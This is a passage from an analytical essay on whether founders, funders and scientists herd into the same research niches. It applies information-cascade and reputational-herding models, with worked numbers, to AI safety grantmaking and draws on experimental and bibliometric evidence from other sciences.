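After two founders have chosen testing, the chance that testing is better, given the public evidence, is 84%. It is still 84% when the fiftieth testing group opens, because the other 48 founders' choices added no evidence. If somebody then publishes a study that is as reliable as one founder's research and favours security, the chance falls to 70%. The next founder whose own research favours security puts it at 50%, goes with her own research and opens a security group. A second study favouring security would bring the chance based on public evidence back to 50%, where it was before the first group opened.

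This fragility does not lessen as a cascade grows, which distinguishes cascades from independent agreement and from other kinds of conformity. Bikhchandani and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that a longer bandwagon is harder to stop when people conform because others punish dissent, because a product is more useful if everyone has it, or because they like to fit in.

Even a suspicion that the world has changed can break a cascade. In one of the review's examples, there is a 10% chance that the better option has been redrawn at random, and so a 5% chance that it is now a different one, yet behaviour reverses more than 9% of the time. That result requires people with better private evidence than the founders have. With the founders' evidence, the chance of a redraw would have to reach about 42% before anyone in the cascade returned to her own research.

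The prediction that cascades are fragile assumes that people realize how little the followers knew. Someone who mistakes fifty testing groups for fifty independent opinions will grow more confident with each new group. The review describes a model by Bohren in which people who make this mistake can become almost certain of something false. A cascade among such people would not be fragile, so the prediction depends on how real people interpret what others do.

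### How people behave in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt ran the first well-known test, reported in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They chose one of two urns without telling participants which. Each participant saw a private draw from that urn, then they announced their guesses in turn and earned money if they were right. Cascades formed, as the theory predicts, in most rounds where the early evidence leaned one way.

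However, a participant's choice may match the theory even if she didn't reason as it assumes, because in many positions the rational guess and her own signal point to the same urn. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested how participants reasoned and found little sign of Bayesian reasoning. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their data much better.

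The largest analyses agree that people tend to trust themselves too much. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined 13 such experiments, which gave enough decisions to estimate from the results which choice would have paid best in each situation, without assuming that earlier players had been rational. The average participant went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough. Based on figures in a 2008 version of the paper, when following others was the better choice, participants earned 53% of what they could have, hardly more than they would have earned by guessing at random.

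That estimate was probably too harsh. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment that borrows Weizsäcker's title, objected that he had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had set it and told the players. They repeated the analysis with the true values on 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants, about 95% of them the same as his. The bias remained but shrank:

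- Participants who should have followed others did so 60% of the time, where Weizsäcker had found 44%.
- They earned 87% of the possible amount in those situations.
- The average participant began to follow when her own signal had a 61% chance of being wrong, where Weizsäcker's figure was 68% and a rational player's would be 50%.

The third founder thinks her research has a 70% chance of being wrong, which is only a little above either threshold. Many people in her place would have opened a security group. That would have lowered their own chances of being right, but the fourth founder would have learned something from their choice. Wrong cascades should therefore take hold more slowly among real people than in the model.

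Once a crowd has formed, though, it may be harder to break than the model implies. In *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, March and Ziegelmeyer (2018) had seven participants guess publicly, one after another, using private signals that were right two thirds of the time. Eight others saw these guesses and then guessed privately, with signals that were right 57%, 67% or 86% of the time. A run of identical public guesses, however long, carried no more evidence than about two of the public players' signals, or odds of 4 to 1. A signal that is right 86% of the time gives odds of 6 to 1, so participants who had one should always have followed it. Yet on average they followed the crowd instead once it had a lead of four or more guesses. They would have earned more without seeing anyone else's guesses.

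People with the weakest signals made the opposite mistake and relied on them too much. When computers known to play rationally replaced the public players, the well-informed followed even more readily, which suggests that doubts about other people's judgement normally hold them back. The participants were students or volunteers guessing for small sums, and a founder committing several years to a niche may think harder. But the theory relies on well-informed latecomers to break a wrong cascade, and in this experiment those people followed others too much.

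### What happens when each follower makes the niche less attractive

In the ten-group example, each newcomer to niche A reduced the credit that the next could expect there, until one chose B. The basic cascade model leaves out this effect. *Congested Observational Learning* (Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues, 2014) adds it by subtracting from the payoff of a choice an amount for congestion, which grows with the number of people who have already made that choice. One of its examples is market entry, where a company expects less profit from a market that others have entered.

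Suppose the better niche is worth 100 to a founder and the worse one nothing, and each organization already in a niche reduces its value to her by 15. The first two founders choose testing, as before. The third, whose research favours security, still thinks testing is 70% likely to be better, so its expected advantage is 70 − 30 = 40. Crowding from the two groups already there takes away only 30, so she follows them. A fourth founder whose research also favours security sees the same advantage of 40, but crowding from three groups now takes away 45, so she opens a security group. If her research had favoured testing, the advantage would have been about 85 and she would have chosen testing. Her choice therefore reveals what she found, and congestion has ended the cascade after one uninformative follower.

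With a congestion penalty of 5 per organization, the herd lasts longer. Founders three to eight all follow, and the ninth is the first to use her own research. A penalty of 90 is so strong that founders may alternate between the niches regardless of their research. The niches then fill evenly, and nobody learns which is better. Eyster and colleagues call this a cascade too, even though there is no herd, because people's choices no longer depend on their evidence.

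Moderate congestion therefore helps by sending some people elsewhere and by making their choices informative. Eyster and colleagues show how large the second effect can be when signals are right two thirds of the time. Without congestion, the public can never become more than 80% sure which option is better. If each earlier person who chose an option lowers a newcomer's payoff from it by a tenth of the value of being right, public confidence eventually passes 96%. If the reduction is a hundredth, confidence eventually passes 99.6%, but this takes much longer because a long queue has to build up before anyone looks elsewhere. For a field with a few dozen organizations, how long the public takes to become confident may matter more than how confident it eventually becomes.

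There is little experimental evidence on congestion. Eyster and colleagues mention an internet experiment in which congestion shortened runs of identical choices only modestly, and a laboratory experiment in which people responded strongly to it.

Congestion has these effects only if it hurts the founder herself, and a donor who funds the ninth group as readily as the first shields her from it. Eyster and colleagues suggest that a planner could create the missing disincentive by charging for the more popular choice and paying the money out as a subsidy. A donor could do something similar by offering larger or longer grants in niches with few organizations.

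### When the model would apply to founders

Founders could form a cascade if they were unsure which niche was best, had each done some research, and could see which organizations donors had funded but not why. They would also need to choose at different times and want roughly the same thing, so that one founder's choice was evidence for another. For example, a founder with a rare skill in cryptography learns little from the choices of people who lack it.

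Founders can see the websites of funded organizations, but someone who considered a niche and gave it up usually leaves no trace. The review by Bikhchandani and colleagues covers a model by Guarino, Harmgart and Huck in which people see how many others adopted something but not how many rejected it, and don't know their own place in the order. In that model, only a cascade of adoption can occur, and in a large population one always does, whether or not the thing is any good. If people know roughly how late they arrived, they can also draw a conclusion from a low count. To a newcomer in 2026, an empty niche might mean that many able people looked at it and walked away, though it might equally mean that nobody has looked.

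Newcomers could still settle in the wrong niche even if they saw the results of earlier choices. In another model from the review, option a is worth either 1 or −1, option b is worth either 2 or −2, and everyone learns an option's value as soon as one person tries it. If the early evidence favours a and it proves to be worth 1, people may keep choosing it forever and never discover that b was worth 2. Similarly, a successful first testing group could attract founders who never find out what a security group would have achieved.

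The model's coarse choices also matter. A founder who must pick one niche reveals only which she prefers, not by how much. Donors can reveal more because they choose amounts. A donor who gives a tenth of what an applicant requested shows her doubts to anyone who knows the size of the request.

Cascades are harder to recognize when founders can choose when to act, as real founders can. Those with weak evidence gain the most from letting someone else go first. The review describes a model by Zhang in which everyone waits until the best-informed person acts, and then the others all follow at once. An observer would see a group of new organizations appear suddenly and might well attribute it to an event that affected all the founders, even though the whole group rested on one person's evidence.

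The main objection to applying this to AI safety is that cascades require people's reasons to be hidden from one another, and people in the field publish their reasoning at length. Hobbhahn and the funders who answered him argued in public, and Coefficient Giving publishes lists of projects it would like to see. Bikhchandani and colleagues accepted from the start that people who can communicate credibly and at no cost should converge on the right choice.

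The objection is a good one, but cascades can survive partial disclosure. In one extension of the model, each person learns the private signal of the person just before her, and wrong cascades still form and can last forever. Cascades also survive when people can ask one another for reasons but asking takes a little effort, because eventually following works well enough that nobody bothers to ask. Reading a forty-page research agenda takes this kind of effort. Even people who hear the reasons may not believe them. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008), in *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets*, note that merely telling people something often fails to convince them, and a founder who explains why her niche matters is usually also raising money for it.

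Whether newcomers follow one another into the wrong niche also depends on what they publish. A founder who writes that she is 80% confident that testing is the right niche may have reached that figure partly by counting the testing groups that already exist. If so, readers who add her confidence to their own count of those groups use the same evidence twice. They would learn more if she described the evidence she had before looking at anyone else's choice.

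Open discussion can even produce uniformity without a cascade. The model assumes that founders make independent mistakes. If twenty founders instead rely on one widely read essay that is right 70% of the time, all twenty will be wrong together 30% of the time, and pooling their opinions won't help. That would be a common shock rather than a cascade, because the founders would sincerely favour the niche they chose.

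## Why might funders back what other funders have backed?

The founders in a cascade care only about finding the better niche. A grantmaker at a foundation also cares about her career, and her employer has to infer her judgement from the grants she makes and how they turn out. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this kind of career concern can lead investment managers to copy other managers while ignoring substantial evidence of their own. The argument also applies to grantmakers, and to anyone else who spends other people's money and wants a reputation for spending it well.

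### Why being wrong in company costs less

Scharfstein and Stein assume that skilled decision makers tend to see the same evidence, while unskilled ones see noise. Skilled funders would tend to notice the same real strengths in a project and be misled by the same false ones, so two funders who agree are more likely to be skilled than two who disagree.

*Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) sets out a simple version of the model, which these numbers illustrate. Ann and Beth each decide whether to back a new kind of project, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Half of all funders are able, but no funder knows whether she is one of them. An able funder's evidence is right 80% of the time, and other funders' evidence is right 50% of the time. If Ann and Beth are both able, they see the same evidence. Otherwise, errors in their evidence are independent. Ann decides first and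 follows her evidence. Beth sees Ann's decision before making her own, and everyone later learns whether the project was good.

Suppose Ann backs the project, Beth declines, and it turns out to be good. Beth was wrong alone, so observers know that the two are not both able. Three combinations remain, all equally likely beforehand. If only Ann is able, this result had a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If only Beth is able, it was 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and if neither is, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The chance that Beth is able is therefore

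0.1 / (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.25), or about 13%.

If both had been wrong, observers would also have to consider the possibility (probability 0.2) that both are able but were unlucky. Beth's chance of being able would then be (0.2 + 0.1) / (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.25), or about 46%.

| How Beth's choice turns out | Chance that she is able, in observers' eyes |
|---|---|
| Right, and Ann was right too | 65% |
| Right alone | 53% |
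| Wrong, and Ann was wrong too | 46% |
| Wrong alone | 13% |

Now suppose that Ann has backed the project and Beth's evidence is against it. With one finding on each side, Beth thinks the project has a 50% chance of being good. Declining would leave her reputation at 53% if she is right and 13% if she is wrong, an average of 33%. Backing it would leave her reputation at 65% if she is right and 46% if she is wrong, an average of about 56%, so she backs it. She would look somewhat better being right with Ann than being right alone, but she backs the project mainly because she would look much worse if she were wrong alone.

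Those figures assume that observers think Beth's choice reflects her own evidence. Once they realize that she would have followed Ann anyway, they learn nothing from her agreement, and her reputation stays at 50%. She still follows, because choosing differently would show that her evidence conflicted with Ann's and reduce her reputation to 33% on average. As in a cascade, observers then can't infer her evidence from her choice. But a founder in a cascade follows because the others are probably right, whereas Beth would follow even if she thought Ann was as likely to be wrong as right.

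### When the result needs correlated evidence

Scharfstein and Stein believed that this kind of herding occurs only if able people make the same mistakes. If Ann's and Beth's mistakes were always independent, observers would judge Beth only by whether she was right. They would put the chance that she was able at 62% if she was right and 29% if she was wrong. With the evidence evenly balanced, she would average 45% whether she backed the project or declined it, so she would have no reason to hide what she found.

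Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in a comment, also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, that this tie occurs only when the project is equally likely to be good or bad at the start. Suppose instead that it starts with a 60% chance of being good. Ann's favourable finding and Beth's unfavourable one cancel out, so the chance is still 60%. Beth can expect a reputation of 48% if she backs the project and 42% if she declines, so she follows Ann even though their mistakes are independent.

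This can waste money. If a bad project does twice as much harm as a good one does good, a funder who cared about results would decline a project with a 60% chance of being good, because its expected value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. Beth backs it because her reputation depends on how often she is right, regardless of how much harm her mistakes do. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that a herd is certain to form eventually in a long line of such funders, much as it does in a cascade.

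They also described three situations in which herding does require correlated evidence:

- The funders are judging unrelated projects. Ann's choice then tells Beth nothing about her own project, so she has no reason to follow unless able funders' evidence is correlated anyway. Ottaviani and Sørensen find it hard to see why it would be.
- Beth has some idea of her own ability. In the example, a funder who privately thinks she is 60% likely to be able would contradict Ann if their mistakes were independent, but would follow if able funders err together. With correlated evidence, she needs to be about 67% sure of herself before she will break ranks.
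- Funders sometimes find conclusive evidence. If mistakes are independent, somebody who finds it will speak up and end the herd. If they are correlated, she may stay silent even with proof that the project will fail, particularly if Ann has a good reputation or able funders are only slightly better than poor ones.

But confidence does not always improve decisions. A funder who wants to look capable may contradict a colleague just to appear independent. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this "antiherding" and note that some people with weak evidence do it in the model too.

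### A test on stock analysts

Stock analysts are easier to study than grantmakers because anyone can compare their published forecasts with their rivals' and with what later happened. Yan (2025), in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, modelled their behaviour and predicted that analysts with better reputations would herd less, because they have more confidence in their own information and one bad forecast harms them less. Yan then tested this by comparing analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability, before and after the award, and found that the winners herded less afterwards.

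An award could have this effect even if nobody herds to protect a reputation. A winner who trusts her own judgment more has less reason to learn from others, so she would be less likely to join an information cascade. Yan's model therefore includes a second prediction, based on how much analysts' information overlaps. When other analysts mostly know what she knows, an analyst who wants to learn should follow them less, because she can learn little from their forecasts. An analyst protecting her reputation should follow them more, because disagreeing with people who have the same information suggests that she misread it. Yan found the results as a whole consistent with the reputational explanation.

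But an award can also change an analyst's incentives. *Do Professional Rankings Affect Analyst Behavior?* compares analysts who just won a place in a well-known ranking with those who just missed one. Winners' forecasts and recommendations became more optimistic, which the study attributes to winners using their new influence to bring in commissions and advance their careers. Such optimism could also move an analyst away from the crowd even if her fear of being wrong alone hasn't changed.

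### Fear of standing out, dislike of risk and difficulty of judging

Suppose three funders turn down an unusual project with a 10% chance of success. One may dislike risk and would turn it down whatever other funders did. A second would back it if another funder had, because they would share the blame for a failure. A third isn't afraid of risk or blame, but all her experience comes from ordinary projects and she cannot see why this one might work.

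From outside, all three funders seem to avoid novelty, but they need different remedies. If funders' choices were secret, Beth could follow her own evidence, while the other two would behave as before. A budget reserved for risky work would help the risk-averse funder, and the third needs a colleague who understands the subject.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-controlled evidence on novelty, from an experiment with an American medical school that was inviting research ideas on endocrine disease. The team recruited 142 researchers to review the 150 proposals received. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, making 2,130 scores in all. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or how anyone else had scored them, so they could not copy one another.

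A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in some 21 million earlier papers. After they controlled for the subject, the applicant's record and the form of the proposal, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points below the least novel. Nearly all of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals, and at low levels of novelty, a little more raised scores.

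The size of that penalty is less certain than the randomized design suggests, because Boudreau and colleagues could assign reviewers at random but not novelty. Without the controls, the penalty was only 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The controls were available for only 689 scores, which come from roughly 50 proposals at about 14 reviewers each. Boudreau and colleagues argue that the controls account for almost all the differences between proposals, leaving little for a hidden factor to explain. But with so few proposals and so many controls, such a close fit could arise almost automatically.

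Boudreau and colleagues also found that reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own field, scoring the closest matches about one point lower than the most distant. This result is more secure because reviewers were randomly assigned, and it counts against the idea that they mark down whatever they are unsure about, since they should have been least sure about distant fields. The harshness didn't vary with a reviewer's seniority or a proposal's novelty, though one might expect it to if reviewers were protecting their territory. They conclude that experts see more flaws in familiar work and misjudge work that departs from what they know, but concede that highly novel proposals may really have been worse on average.

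Grant reviewers can therefore penalize novelty even when they have nobody to follow and no public reputation at stake. A funder's reluctance to back unusual work doesn't by itself show that she is herding. The experiment also doesn't rule out herding among funders who can see one another's decisions, since it removed the conditions under which they might herd. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of the European Research Council that found a bias against applicants with a history of high-risk research, mainly in the first stage, when panel members had only a short description and a CV. All three motives could operate in that setting, and Schweiger and colleagues think more studies are needed to confirm and explain the finding.

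### What happens when a funder tolerates failure

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH awarded the grant but advised him to drop that project. He spent most of his effort on it anyway. When he applied for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize for the technique in 2007.

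Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* and suspect few scientists would take such a gamble. The NIH usually funds defined projects for three to five years and is unforgiving at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, selects people instead of projects. It typically supports them for at least two five-year terms, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first review. Scientists who lose support still get two years of funding while they look for more.

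Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with a control group from 393 winners of early-career prizes, who depended mainly on the NIH. They gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists before appointment. On their preferred estimates, HHMI support had these effects:

- Scientists published 39% more papers.
- They published 96% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations.
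- They also published 35% more "flops", papers with fewer citations than their least-cited earlier one.

If HHMI had merely picked scientists who were about to do well, those scientists should have had more successes and fewer failures. They had more of both, which suggests that they were taking bigger risks. They also used newer keywords in their papers and moved further from their earlier subjects.

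But HHMI did not choose scientists at random, and its jury may have seen promise that the statistics do not capture. HHMI's support also differs from an NIH grant in several ways, including the money, freedom, feedback and prestige. The study therefore does not isolate the effect of longer grants. It also does not measure herding, because it examines what scientists do after they receive money, not how funders choose them.

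HHMI's jury relied partly on NIH's funding decisions, counting NIH grants in a candidate's favour as a sign that she could manage a laboratory. This was sensible, but it meant that scientists whose ideas NIH panels disliked also had a worse chance with HHMI, which wanted bold ideas. HHMI scientists' NIH applications received worse scores than the control group's. The panels may have disliked riskier work, or the HHMI scientists may have put less care into applications for money they didn't need.

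### How concentrated is AI safety funding?

In the example of Ann and Beth, each funder could support the project alone. In AI safety, one funder is far larger than the rest. *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of the funding platform Manifund, put annual spending on AI safety in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If the total was below $1 billion, Coefficient Giving's $351 million in 2025 was more than a third of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor, spends less than $40 million a year, according to Max Nadeau, who makes technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving. On these figures, Coefficient Giving gave at least eight times as much.

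A more exact share is hard to calculate because Manifund's *Trace* collects AI safety grants from public sources, and donors may announce a grant months after deciding on it. Hazell (2026) guessed in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people in the world work as AI safety grantmakers. In a group that small, grantmakers can easily learn what their colleagues have backed.

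The employees and early investors of AI companies could soon change this. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects wealth from AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. That projection covers all causes, and nobody has promised the money. If AI safety received 2.5% of it, the field would gain $1 billion a year, about as much as Coefficient Giving was on track to commit in 2026.

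Many new donors would make the field less dependent on one funder's judgement, but they would also make herding easier. People who became rich at the same two companies are likely to have similar information, which is the condition Scharfstein and Stein emphasized, and few of them have a record as donors. They are spending their own money, so no employer will judge them, but they may still care what former colleagues think, and the advisers they hire will have careers to protect. If the donors give their money to existing grantmakers to distribute, one funder could end up directing even more of the field's funding. Because their wealth depends on the same few share prices, a fall in AI stocks could also make them all cut back at once, without any imitation.

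### Can the largest funder herd?

A funder that moves first and supplies most of the money has nobody to follow. Coefficient Giving is in the same position as Ann, who uses her own evidence in the model. Its employees could still herd among themselves, since Scharfstein and Stein also apply their model to decisions inside firms. A junior grantmaker who has just heard her director praise a proposal is in much the same position as Beth.

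A dominant funder can cause clustering by having preferences. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, published a guide to 21 areas of technical research that it wanted to fund. It starred its favourites and put a dagger beside those for which it would set a high bar. It advised applicants who had a choice to avoid the areas with daggers and ideally pick a starred one. Applicants who followed this advice would cluster even if no applicant or funder copied another. Shielding grantmakers from blame would not disperse these applicants, but a second large funder with different preferences might.

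Smaller funders are in Beth's position, and the leader's reputation makes it riskier for them to disagree. Suppose observers are already 90% sure that Ann is able. If Beth contradicts her, Beth's reputation falls to 9% on average, compared with 33% when Ann was an unknown. People can also rarely tell whether a safety project succeeded. If the outcome never becomes known, observers can judge Beth only by whether she agreed with Ann. Taking her choice at face value, they would think it 60% likely that she is able if she agreed and 33% likely if she didn't.

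The Long-Term Future Fund manager who suspected other funders of following Open Philanthropy may have been describing reputational herding. But smaller funders might also follow the largest one because it has more staff to investigate applicants, in which case they would be learning from it. They also have a good reason not to follow it, since a small grant achieves more where the largest donor gives nothing. Some grantmakers do look for different work. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* sets out one grantmaker's plan to support technical research ambitious enough to apply to systems far more capable than people.

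Lack of staff could also explain why funders keep to familiar work. Peter Favaloro, another grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of technical grantmakers had held back its safety funding for a year or two, though it had also found surprisingly few excellent proposals that were ready to fund. Nadeau writes that after a colleague who knew interpretability and theoretical research joined him, the foundation made more grants of more kinds, because the colleague attracted better proposals, judged them faster and was more comfortable defending them. This suggests that the difficulty of judging unfamiliar work had been an obstacle. Reputation may also matter, because a grantmaker who cannot defend an unusual choice to her colleagues has more to fear if it fails.

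### Is funding biased against ambitious research?

In May 2026 Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, wrote on the forum LessWrong that he wished safety researchers would choose more ambitious problems. "Unfortunately, job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition," he added. His examples of ambitious work included the theory of deep learning, some interpretability research, and agent foundations, which studies the basic theory of goal-directed systems.

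Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a safety organization that Coefficient Giving funds, accepted the point about jobs, many of which are at AI companies that steer people towards their current problems. He did not really agree about funding. He could not think of any ambitious directions that he wanted the field to encourage more, and he thought LessWrong readers were too credulous about new ones. When Braun cited Steven Byrnes, who studies AI that might work like a brain, Shlegeris replied that Byrnes does have funding.

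Braun answered that he had never meant such work could not get funding. He expected Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much doing less ambitious research at an AI company. He thought ambitious grant proposals were hard to judge because they seldom have good short-term milestones. He said Coefficient Giving seemed to be trying to overcome this, and that he would say the same about probably any research field. His explanation is therefore closer to the one Boudreau and colleagues favour than to Scharfstein and Stein's. Another participant argued that only a few dozen people can seriously evaluate such proposals, and that most of them strongly prefer their own directions.

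Nadeau then said he could quickly think of about $40 million in grants that Coefficient Giving had made over the previous year for technical research that used mathematical methods to seek stronger assurances of safety. He counted only researchers who were trying to prevent AI from pursuing the wrong goals and who knew LessWrong's writing on the subject well. The sum exceeded what the foundation had spent on its two main calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024. He did not think this sum was enough or that it settled the argument, but he thought it limited how strong the bias could be.

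It does rule out the claim that the largest funder refuses to support ambitious work, which Braun had not made. It is also probably an underestimate, since Nadeau was listing grants from memory, and his definition leaves out ambitious research that isn't mathematical. As a share of the foundation's spending it is modest, about 11% of what it committed in 2025 and less than 4% of the total it expected for 2026. (Those totals include security and training, so its share of research grants would be higher.)

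A funding total can't show whether a funder is biased, because bias depends on how the funder treats proposals of equal merit. Suppose a funder receives good proposals for $80 million of ambitious work and $400 million of ordinary work, and funds $40 million of the ambitious work and $300 million of the ordinary work. It has funded half of the good ambitious work and three quarters of the good ordinary work, so it is biased against ambitious work. If the good ambitious proposals had totaled only $50 million, the same $40 million would be 80% of them, and any bias would favor ambitious work. Nadeau's figure is compatible with both cases. Telling them apart would require knowing which proposals the foundation rejected and how good they were, and Braun considers their quality difficult to judge.

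Nadeau said that many of the grants dated from the previous few months, so Braun's complaint may have described earlier years better than 2026. Researchers who chose their subjects when such grants were scarcer will not all change direction at once. More grants would also do little to close the pay gap Braun described, unless they paid close to company salaries.

Nobody in the exchange attributed any bias to funders copying one another, and $40 million from a single foundation can't show whether they do. Smaller funders could check their own decisions for reputational herding by having grantmakers score each proposal before learning what Coefficient Giving thought of it, then score it again privately afterwards. A grantmaker who changes her score believes she has learned something about the proposal. If she keeps a low score but votes for the grant anyway, she is herding to protect her reputation,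 as Beth did.

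## How strongly do scientists follow the crowd, and what does it cost to move them?

Funders can choose only among the proposals they receive, and researchers may have crowded into the same topics long before they apply for grants. AI safety is too young to show how such habits develop, but decades of publications in older sciences record what researchers chose to study. *Research topic choice* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) reviews attempts to explain those choices. Scholars still disagree about whether scientists broadly pick the topics that bring the greatest rewards or mostly follow their social surroundings, identities and earlier work. Scientists' stated reasons also don't match their observed behaviour, and it is unclear how studying a topic comes to be rewarded.

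### How often biomedical scientists return to known ground

The US National Library of Medicine tags biomedical articles with the chemicals they discuss, which provides a record of what scientists study. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013) used the tags on about 6.5 million abstracts to build a network, in which two chemicals counted as linked from the year after they first appeared in the same article. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in articles repeated known ones, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a chemical that nobody had studied before.

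These shares hardly changed in 25 years, although the number of untried pairs of known chemicals for every studied pair rose from 22 in 1983 to 188 in 2008. Foster and colleagues infer that scientists' preference for known links rose sharply. But they count every possible pair as an opportunity, when no chemist chooses from 16 billion pairs and most are probably not worth an experiment. A repeated link does not necessarily mean a repeated study, since two articles on the same drug and protein can address different questions. The data also omit failed projects, which makes risky work look rarer than it is.

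Citations give scientists a reason to be cautious. Articles that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, those with a new link 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. But a project earns nothing if it never reaches publication. If a repeat project has a 90% chance of publication, a project seeking a new link pays equally well only if its chance is at least

0.9 × 8.38 / 11.00, or about 69%.

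A project with a new chemical would have to succeed 58% of the time to match the citations expected from a safer project. Foster and colleagues doubt that risky projects succeed that often, though they had no data on failures. If they are right, a scientist who wanted only citations would do better to choose safer projects. Some take the risk anyway, perhaps in the hope of a prize. Winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry used the riskier strategies more often than other scientists.

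*Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery* (Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues, 2015), by the same group, examined how much this caution slows discovery. It treated science as a series of experiments that gradually uncover a network of molecules. The group ran thousands of strategies on a supercomputer and counted how many experiments each one needed (UChicago Medicine, *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, 2015). Real scientists stayed close to central, well-known molecules, and did so more as their field aged, whereas the efficient strategies became riskier with time. In new fields, however, concentrating on a small part of the network worked well, because many of the experiments there succeed.

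Counting experiments in this way makes a repeated experiment look mostly wasteful, even though it may reveal that an earlier finding was wrong. Neither study can show that scientists imitate one another, because a thousand chemists who work on the same protein may have followed one another, or they may each have seen that it matters in cancer.

### Why most human genes get little attention

Genes make it easier to separate the two, because biologists can measure many of a gene's properties independently of its popularity. About 5% of human protein-coding genes account for half of the publications. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* (2018), Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues collected 430 physical, chemical and biological features of nearly 13,000 genes. They trained a statistical model on 90% of the genes and used it to predict how many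 publications each of the remaining 10% had. The predicted and true rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Just 15 of the features did almost as well. They included how much of a gene's product the body makes, how long the gene is and how much positive charge its protein carries. Biologists had already suspected that all 15 affect how easy a gene is to study with traditional laboratory methods. Laboratories with the same equipment could therefore have settled on the same genes without copying one another.

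But early choices about which genes to study lasted. Genes that somebody had reported on by 1991 made up 16% of all genes but still accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. A gene's share of publications in 2011–2015 had a correlation of 0.84 with its share in earlier years. When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of publications on related genes in animals such as mice and flies, the correlation between their predictions and the actual shares rose to 0.87.

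Popular genes tend to be more important. The most studied were about three to five times as likely as the least studied to show signs of medical or biological significance, such as a link to a disease in genome-wide surveys, but the researchers estimated the gap in attention at about 13-fold. Features of the genes, together with the dates of early animal research, were also a better predictor of how the NIH divided its funding (a correlation of 0.70) than known links between genes and diseases (0.43).

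Technical difficulty no longer explains all of this neglect. About 27% of genes had never received as much attention as one full publication, but Stoeger and colleagues found existing data that could help someone plan an experiment for 83% of them. They estimated that if recent trends continued, biologists would need at least five decades to study every gene sufficiently.

Experiments that measure thousands of genes at once often pick out little-studied ones. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* found that researchers shift towards familiar genes when they summarize and write up their results, and that later studies don't reverse this. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* found that the habit persisted in early research on the disease, which passed over genes identified in genome-wide data unless biologists had already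 studied them for other reasons. The study could not yet determine how much each gene mattered in COVID-19.

A scientist may pick a familiar gene because others have already made the chemical tools she needs and their results help her interpret her own, so her choice isn't necessarily herding. A common cause seems to have started the clustering, and the accumulated knowledge and materials then kept it going. Removing the original cause did little to change this, because by then the popular genes were easier to work on.

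### When a new tool sends everyone to the same place

AI tools may be having a similar effect across the natural sciences. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from six disciplines, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, which made up about 311,000, or 0.75%, of the total. They used another model to map papers so that those on similar subjects lay close together, then measured how widely samples of papers were spread. The median spread was 4.63% smaller for samples of papers that used AI than for samples of other papers. The gap appeared in more than 70% of about two hundred subfields.

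Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. But the 4.63% figure is a difference between two sets of papers, not a change in science as a whole over time. Fewer than one paper in a hundred involves AI, so AI could hardly have narrowed all of science by that much.

Individual scientists have strong reasons to follow others in using AI. Those who used it published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Some of that difference may come from who chooses to use AI, but AI users still had an advantage over non-users with similar early careers.

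Hao and colleagues also examined why scientists' use of AI concentrates on some topics. A topic's popularity, its earlier impact and funders' priorities had almost no relation to how much scientists used AI on it, but the amount of available data appeared to matter a great deal. This looks much more like a common shock than imitation. A new method arrived that worked best where data were plentiful, and people who wanted to use it went there.

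### Why a popular topic can reward those who join it

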